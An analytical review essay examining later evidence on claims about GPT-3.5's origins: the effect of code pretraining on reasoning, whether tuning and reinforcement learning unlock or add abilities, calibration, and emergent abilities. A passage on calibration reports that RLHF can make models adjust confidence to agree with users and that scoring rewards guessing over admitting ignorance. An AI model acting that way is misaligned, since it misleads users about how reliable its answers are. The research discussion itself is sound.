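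By the end, the text-only model had also been trained on code, but only for 8 billion of its 440 billion tokens. Perhaps a little code late in training gives most of the benefit, or perhaps the mathematics and instructions in the cooldown helped a model that had not been trained on either. The table of recipes can't separate these explanations because it has no reasoning score for a text-only model after a cooldown without code. It also gives only one score per recipe and no estimate of the variation between runs, so a difference of 0.8 points could be noise.

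This study uses "reasoning" broadly. Its average covers eleven tests, including choosing the most likely ending to a story, working out what a pronoun refers to and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The models answered without worked examples, and none of these tests requires written steps. Only an appendix covers school mathematics. The best model there, trained with code at every stage, scored 4.12 per cent on GSM8K, up from 2.9, or about 16 more correct answers out of 1,319. These models are too weak at mathematics to show whether code produces the kind of reasoning that impressed Fu and his co-authors in code-davinci-002.

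The effect also depended on the quality of the code, so a single estimate for all code would be too broad. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the web code with formally verified synthetic Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9 per cent. This relative gain was larger than the gain from adding code to text in the simplest experiment, though the baseline was weaker.

### What improved and what got worse

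Petty and colleagues used even smaller models, with 374 million parameters, but trained five on each mixture, from different random starting points. In one version of the experiment, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with code replacing up to 90 per cent of the English text. In the other, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of English, plus added code that made up as much as half the total. For some tests they also trained models on the same larger totals of English alone, which separates the effect of code from that of extra data.

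Code helped most when the model's output had to resemble code. In one test, researchers fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into a logical notation, then tested them on sentences with familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. When the total amount of training data was fixed, a straight line fitted to the results rises from about 19 per cent accuracy with no code to about 34 per cent with only code. When they added code to a fixed amount of English, the slope was 16.5 points. Adding more English instead lowered accuracy slightly, so the larger amount of data cannot explain the gain from code.

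This experiment is also relevant to Peter Liu's suggestion that closing brackets teaches a model to look far back in a text. The logical notation needs balanced brackets, so Petty and colleagues checked whether code had only made the models better at balancing them. In general it had not. The improvement came from working out which word filled which role in the sentence, which is closer to reasoning than balancing brackets is.

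Arithmetic also improved, more for long numbers than for short ones. With the total amount of training data fixed, the fitted slope was 6 points for one-digit problems and 12 for five-digit problems, although accuracy peaked when code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the data. The models answered these multiple-choice questions directly, so code helped with arithmetic even when they didn't write out the steps.

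Training on code made the models worse at other tasks. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned them to turn active English sentences into passive ones, which also requires recombining familiar parts but produces ordinary English. Their fitted lines imply about 64 per cent accuracy when half the training data was code, against 82 per cent for models trained on the same total amount of English alone. Scores also fell on general knowledge and on finding the shared root of a group of words. They also list understanding implied answers among the losses, but the effect there was close to zero and slightly positive when they added code without removing text.

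Petty and colleagues also tested their models on BIG-bench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out the programming ones. Training on code made results more spread out and strengthened the largest gains. They conclude that code tends to improve performance overall "at a statistically-significant level", but this is too strong for the multiple-choice results they present in detail, where the average did not change significantly. A developer who added code to these models' training data could expect better arithmetic and structured output, and worse results on some language tasks.

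Together, the two studies support the claim that training on code can improve some kinds of reasoning, and their comparisons are much better controlled than the essay's. The benefit is modest, depends on the mix of training data and can disappear later in training.

### Does it have to be code?

Fu and his co-authors suspected that code helps models reason because a program resembles a solution worked out one step at a time. Waheed and colleagues altered code and fine-tuned models on it to find out which of its properties matter. They ran 3,331 experiments on 14 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their main datasets each held 120,000 instructions with answers, either in ordinary language or in ten programming languages.

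They first compared four conditions: no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on language, on code, or on an equal mixture of the two. Code or the mixture came out best on 64 per cent of the language tasks and 86 per cent of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks. Two of the four conditions included code, so one of them would come out best about half the time by chance, which makes the language result weaker than it sounds.

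Next they rewrote the code answers. In some versions, they removed the spaces, replaced keywords with nonsense words or added misleading comments. In others, GPT-4o-mini turned the programs into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts, an invented language or numbered steps in plain English. Almost every change lowered scores somewhat, and damage to the structure lowered them more than damage to names and comments. But pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code on tasks other than writing programs, and even corrupted code remained competitive.

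The numbered steps generally did worst, which fits poorly with the essay's intuition. They kept the order of the procedure but replaced the symbols with plain English, so they should have worked about as well as code if code helped mainly by showing problems solved in sequence. The layout and regularity of code seem to matter more, although rewriting a program as prose may also lose detail that pseudocode keeps.

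None of this directly tests the code hypothesis, which is about pretraining. Fu and his co-authors thought code could give a model a new ability because it made up a sizeable part of the pretraining data, and that there were too few instruction data to do so. Waheed and colleagues started from models that had already finished pretraining, including some from the Llama 3 family, whose pretraining data were 17 per cent code. Corrupted code may work for such a model because the model has seen enough intact code to recognise the pattern. For the same reason, pseudocode might bring out skills that the model first learned from real programs. A direct test would pretrain one model on real code, another on pseudocode and a third on corrupted code, with everything else the same.

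### From small models to GPT-3.5

Whether code caused the improvement in GPT-3.5 depends on what happened at OpenAI, so experiments on small models can only make an answer more or less plausible. The largest models in the controlled studies had 2.8 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of GPT-3's size. Aryabumi and colleagues found similar trends at both sizes they tested, but the gains they describe for the larger size are for three models that had all trained on code. These gains therefore provide little evidence about how the advantage over a text-only model changes with scale.

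The test that Fu and his co-authors proposed would not settle the matter either, because T5 and Flan-T5 differ from code-cushman-001 in architecture as well as training text. A convincing test would have two large models write out their own reasoning. The models would have the same design, amount of training and tuning, but only one would be trained on code. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-3.5. Code could plausibly account for part of the improvement, but the later experiments give no estimate of how much.

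### Where in-context learning comes from

Fu and his co-authors guessed that in-context learning might come from examples of the same task following one another within a batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update to its weights. They said few researchers had studied why pretraining leads to in-context learning, or why in-context learning behaves so differently from fine-tuning.

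The guess needs a small correction, because a GPT-style model predicting a token can use only the earlier text in its own context window, not the other texts in the batch. Similar examples could therefore teach it to learn from context only if they appeared in the same stretch of text, as they do on a web page of quiz questions or in a list of translated phrases. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same passages, with related ones placed together for the first model and scattered for the second, and comparing how much each gains from examples in a prompt.

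Code might help here for a related reason, since programs reuse names and functions, and earlier lines often determine later ones. According to Petty and colleagues, Mueller and others (2024) found that pretraining on code improved in-context learning on tasks that depend on syntax. Petty and colleagues' own models got worse at one syntactic task, turning active sentences into passive ones. But those models learned the task through fine-tuning, and the researchers considered models of that size too small for studying advanced in-context learning. Both results could be right if code makes a model better at using examples in a prompt but leaves it knowing less English grammar.

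## Were the abilities already in the pretrained model, and did they appear suddenly?

The unlocking claim is that instruction tuning and RLHF only bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining, whether from code or ordinary text. Fu and his co-authors inferred this from the small amount of tuning data. Later researchers tested it more directly, though many studied a newer kind of training that the essay did not discuss.

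### The argument from small data

Fu and colleagues base the unlocking claim on two comparisons. They say that OpenAI's instruction-tuning paper reported only 77,000 examples, while GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens. They also note that tuning Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM, took 0.4 per cent as much computation as pretraining. The first comparison uses different units, but if each example is assumed to be 500 tokens long, 77,000 examples come to 38.5 million tokens, or about 0.013 per cent of the pretraining data.

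Tuning's share is so small that it is unlikely to have taught GPT-3.5 anything that takes a lot of text to learn, such as a language or a broad knowledge of medicine. It could still have taught the model smaller things. A model that knows every step of a procedure may need only a few examples to learn to combine them, and developers can train on the same examples several times. In RLHF the model also learns from answers it writes itself, which are not included in a count of example instructions.

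The authors also did not say how much data would be enough to add an ability. They treated 0.4 per cent as too little and PaLM's 5 per cent of code as plenty, without explaining where the threshold lies. Google Research's *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* describes a difficult case for their argument. UL2R, a short second stage of pretraining with a different objective, took about 0.1 per cent extra computation and improved some tasks on which performance had been close to random. Google's researchers wrote that UL2R "unlocks" this performance, but they could equally have written "adds". Deciding which is right requires evidence of what the base model could do beforehand.

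### What base models could already do

Some of that evidence came from OpenAI's Jan Leike. According to the news site The Decoder, he said in November 2022 that text-davinci-003 pleased human raters more "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. Leike was well placed to know, but The Decoder's article gives no scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does give scores, though for a later model. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF version 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining, as the unlocking claim predicts. But RLHF made a large difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The scores don't show whether the base model already had the knowledge to answer correctly but repeated the misconceptions anyway, and OpenAI had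 not checked whether its RLHF data contained the test questions.

The evidence is stronger for the ability to follow instructions. In 2023 Zhou and others made a capable assistant, LIMA, by tuning a base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* later tuned models on only the responses from those examples, leaving out the instructions. These models still beat normally tuned ones in about 43 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean equal quality. Untuned base models won fewer than 10 per cent.

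The same researchers also found out why this works. Given an instruction, a base model already assigns a higher probability to a good response to it than to a good response to a random other instruction, but it assigns a still higher probability to other kinds of text. This is a very direct case of unlocking, because the model can already match a response to its instruction and tuning only has to make responses more likely in general.

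It is less clear whether the same holds for everything else that tuned models do. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models' performance correlated with their base models' performance with examples in the prompt. That fits the unlocking claim, but the correlation would also appear if tuning added roughly the same amount to every model. *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models* cites the opposing argument that tuned models generalise only to tasks that their tuning data cover heavily. If so, tuning teaches particular tasks more than the essay suggests.

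### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Developers of reasoning models now also use reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer, either by comparing a mathematics result with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. Because nobody has to rate the answers, developers can do far more of this training than of the tuning that the essay discussed. The argument that tuning used too little data to create new abilities therefore no longer applies, but it is still an open question what the base model could already do.

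Researchers have mostly tried to answer this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@256 of 92 per cent. The number of attempts can therefore change which of two models looks better, as in this invented example with two problems.

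| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

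With so many attempts, a model might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. They also found that the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more reliably but does not give it new ways to reason.

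Part of this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. To show that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, the researchers measured the probability the base model assigned to it, but they used only two problems and 16 responses per model for each. Their own training runs used 2,000 problems, and they left open whether much longer training would change the result. For ProRL (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved problems the base model never solved, however many attempts they allowed.

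One success in 256 attempts also may not amount to an ability. Someone who can't check the answers gets no benefit from one correct answer among 255 wrong ones. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k doesn't measure practical usefulness, and that a model choosing tokens at random would eventually solve any problem. They reply that base models succeed within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which a laboratory can feasibly run. The unlocking claim is therefore better supported if "already there" means that the model can sometimes do something than if it means that the model can do it when asked.

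Another of their results counts more plainly against the essay. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained, by supervised learning, on long chains of reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model. The smaller model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. The method is similar in form to instruction tuning, but the model has longer and better answers to copy. Supervised tuning can apparently add abilities if the examples contain enough that the model did not already know.

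### Combining old skills

A model that can reverse a word or delete its vowels may still fail to do one after the other. If training makes it succeed, it is debatable whether that counts as a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that it does. The paper's last author is Hao Peng, who co-wrote Fu's essay and is now at the University of Illinois.

Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model with the basic skills to combine them, but supervised tuning did not. A summary posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* also offers an explanation for the pass@k results. As attempts increased, the trained model's lead shrank on easy problems but grew on hard ones, so an average dominated by easy problems could hide what reinforcement learning had added. The paper does not directly contradict the essay, which was about RLHF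 on a small budget, but in it one of the essay's authors now defends the view that reinforcement learning can create skills.

A 2026 conference paper, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, makes the same case with a more tightly controlled experiment. Its researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it took. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this training, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even when given far more attempts. The pretrained version still had a small chance of solving those problems, but too small to rely on.

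Other experiments failed to produce the effect. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each skill, but in almost all cases could not solve problems that combined two skills. The researchers had deliberately left such problems out of the training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the training included combined problems, in the form of chains of three to five calculations. Models improved greatly if their earlier supervised tuning had contained two-part chains, and not at all otherwise. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

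A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. A model that never completes a three-part chain gets no reward for trying, while one that sometimes completes two parts can build on that. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early versions of a model and found that versions with higher pass@k before this training generally had higher pass@k after it. The base model limits reinforcement learning in this sense, but training can move the limit by making rare successes common and bringing harder problems within reach.

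Training on combined problems also seems to help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of linked problems, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when trained on single problems, and the largest scored 78 per cent, compared with 58. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable, but not whether they could solve problems they could never solve before. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked at the form of the solutions. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After training, the models could do this with more numbers than before and with arrangements that had not appeared in training.

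Fu and his co-authors never defined what counts as a new ability, so these results don't refute them outright. If only basic skills count, the unlocking claim can be consistent with all the experiments on combining skills, but then it predicts very little about what a tuned model can do. If a reliable way of combining skills also counts, reinforcement learning can add abilities, and the claim holds only for the lighter tuning of 2022.

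### Did RLHF teach ChatGPT what it does not know?

The essay calls ChatGPT's refusal to answer questions beyond its knowledge "the most amazing part of RLHF". Its authors inferred that RLHF had unlocked a way for the model to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Their example was ChatGPT declining to discuss events after June 2021, but a model could learn to decline from the dates in a question, without learning how reliable its other answers are.

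Calibration is a better test. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80 per cent. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and that its calibration was significantly worse after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. So the base model already had usable information about its own uncertainty, as the unlocking claim would suggest. But post-training made the model's probabilities less reliable, which is the opposite of the effect the essay credits to RLHF.

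GPT-3.5's confidence on medical exam questions was a poor guide to whether it was right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined answers to which the models gave a probability of about 96 per cent. GPT-4's answers were right 93 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5's only 55 per cent. Without scores for GPT-3.5's base model, we can't attribute this overconfidence to RLHF.

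Calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from refusing to answer in conversation, and RLHF can make answers more truthful while making probabilities less reliable, as GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA and MMLU show. Still, later work gives little reason to think tuning generally teaches models to admit ignorance. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, and that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

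It also cites Kalai and others (2025) on why models guess. Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that might be right has a higher expected score than an honest refusal. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. ChatGPT's refusals may therefore have reflected what OpenAI's raters happened to reward.

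### Jumps and how researchers measure them

The essay describes the abilities it traces as emergent, meaning that only large enough models have them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains the argument with one of their examples, adding two four-digit numbers. If the answer has five digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

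| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 95% |

If researchers count only perfect answers, a model's score stays near zero at first and then rises steeply, even though the number of digits it gets right increases steadily.

The blog post accepts this but argues that not every jump is an illusion. One wrong step can ruin the result of a long chain of reasoning, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to judge it. This applies to the chain-of-thought reasoning that impressed Fu and his co-authors. Smooth progress on single steps could still produce a fairly sudden change in what people could use the model for.

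OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 illustrate both points. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on groups of HumanEval programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which turns a product of many small chances into a sum and gives a smoother trend. But it had to restrict the method to problems that every model could solve at least once in many attempts, and it left out the 15 hardest. The forecasts therefore don't show that anyone could predict an ability that smaller models lacked entirely.

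Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained even with better scoring. They compared models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, instead of by size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and school mathematics in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

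Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent has a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that before the threshold. For these two tests, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not repeat this for school mathematics, the only one of these tasks on which the models wrote out their reasoning.

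Their results also undermine the essay's definition of emergence. Models of different sizes performed about equally at the same loss, so size alone does not decide which abilities a model has, and a smaller model could reach the threshold with more training. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, with 175 billion, on MMLU because it had more training data and better filtering. Loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so the threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to all models. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so an ability can have a definite starting point without arriving all at once.

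A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends offset each other at first, and the average rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began improving again. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where the rise would begin, so grouping questions by difficulty may make it possible to predict jumps that look unpredictable in the average.

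Most of the essay's claims don't depend on whether the abilities appeared suddenly or gradually. In either case, OpenAI could have built its models in the order the essay gives, and tuning could have reduced their performance somewhat. The claim that tuning unlocks abilities requires them to be present beforehand, however quickly they developed. Training on code could also improve reasoning gradually.

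Two of the essay's claims do depend on a threshold. The authors write that a model can handle new kinds of instruction once the number used in tuning passes "a certain scale". Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo studied pretraining and model size, so their results can't settle whether that is true. The authors value chain-of-thought because they think it may unlock emergent abilities and "transcend scaling laws", the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training. If performance on individual steps improves smoothly, chain-of-thought may be useful without breaking any such law.

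The dispute also affects the argument for the code hypothesis, which relied on sorting models into those that could and could not do chain-of-thought. A weak model that gets a few steps right but rarely solves a whole problem is wrongly classed as unable to do it, much as text-davinci-001 was before Denny Zhou's correction.
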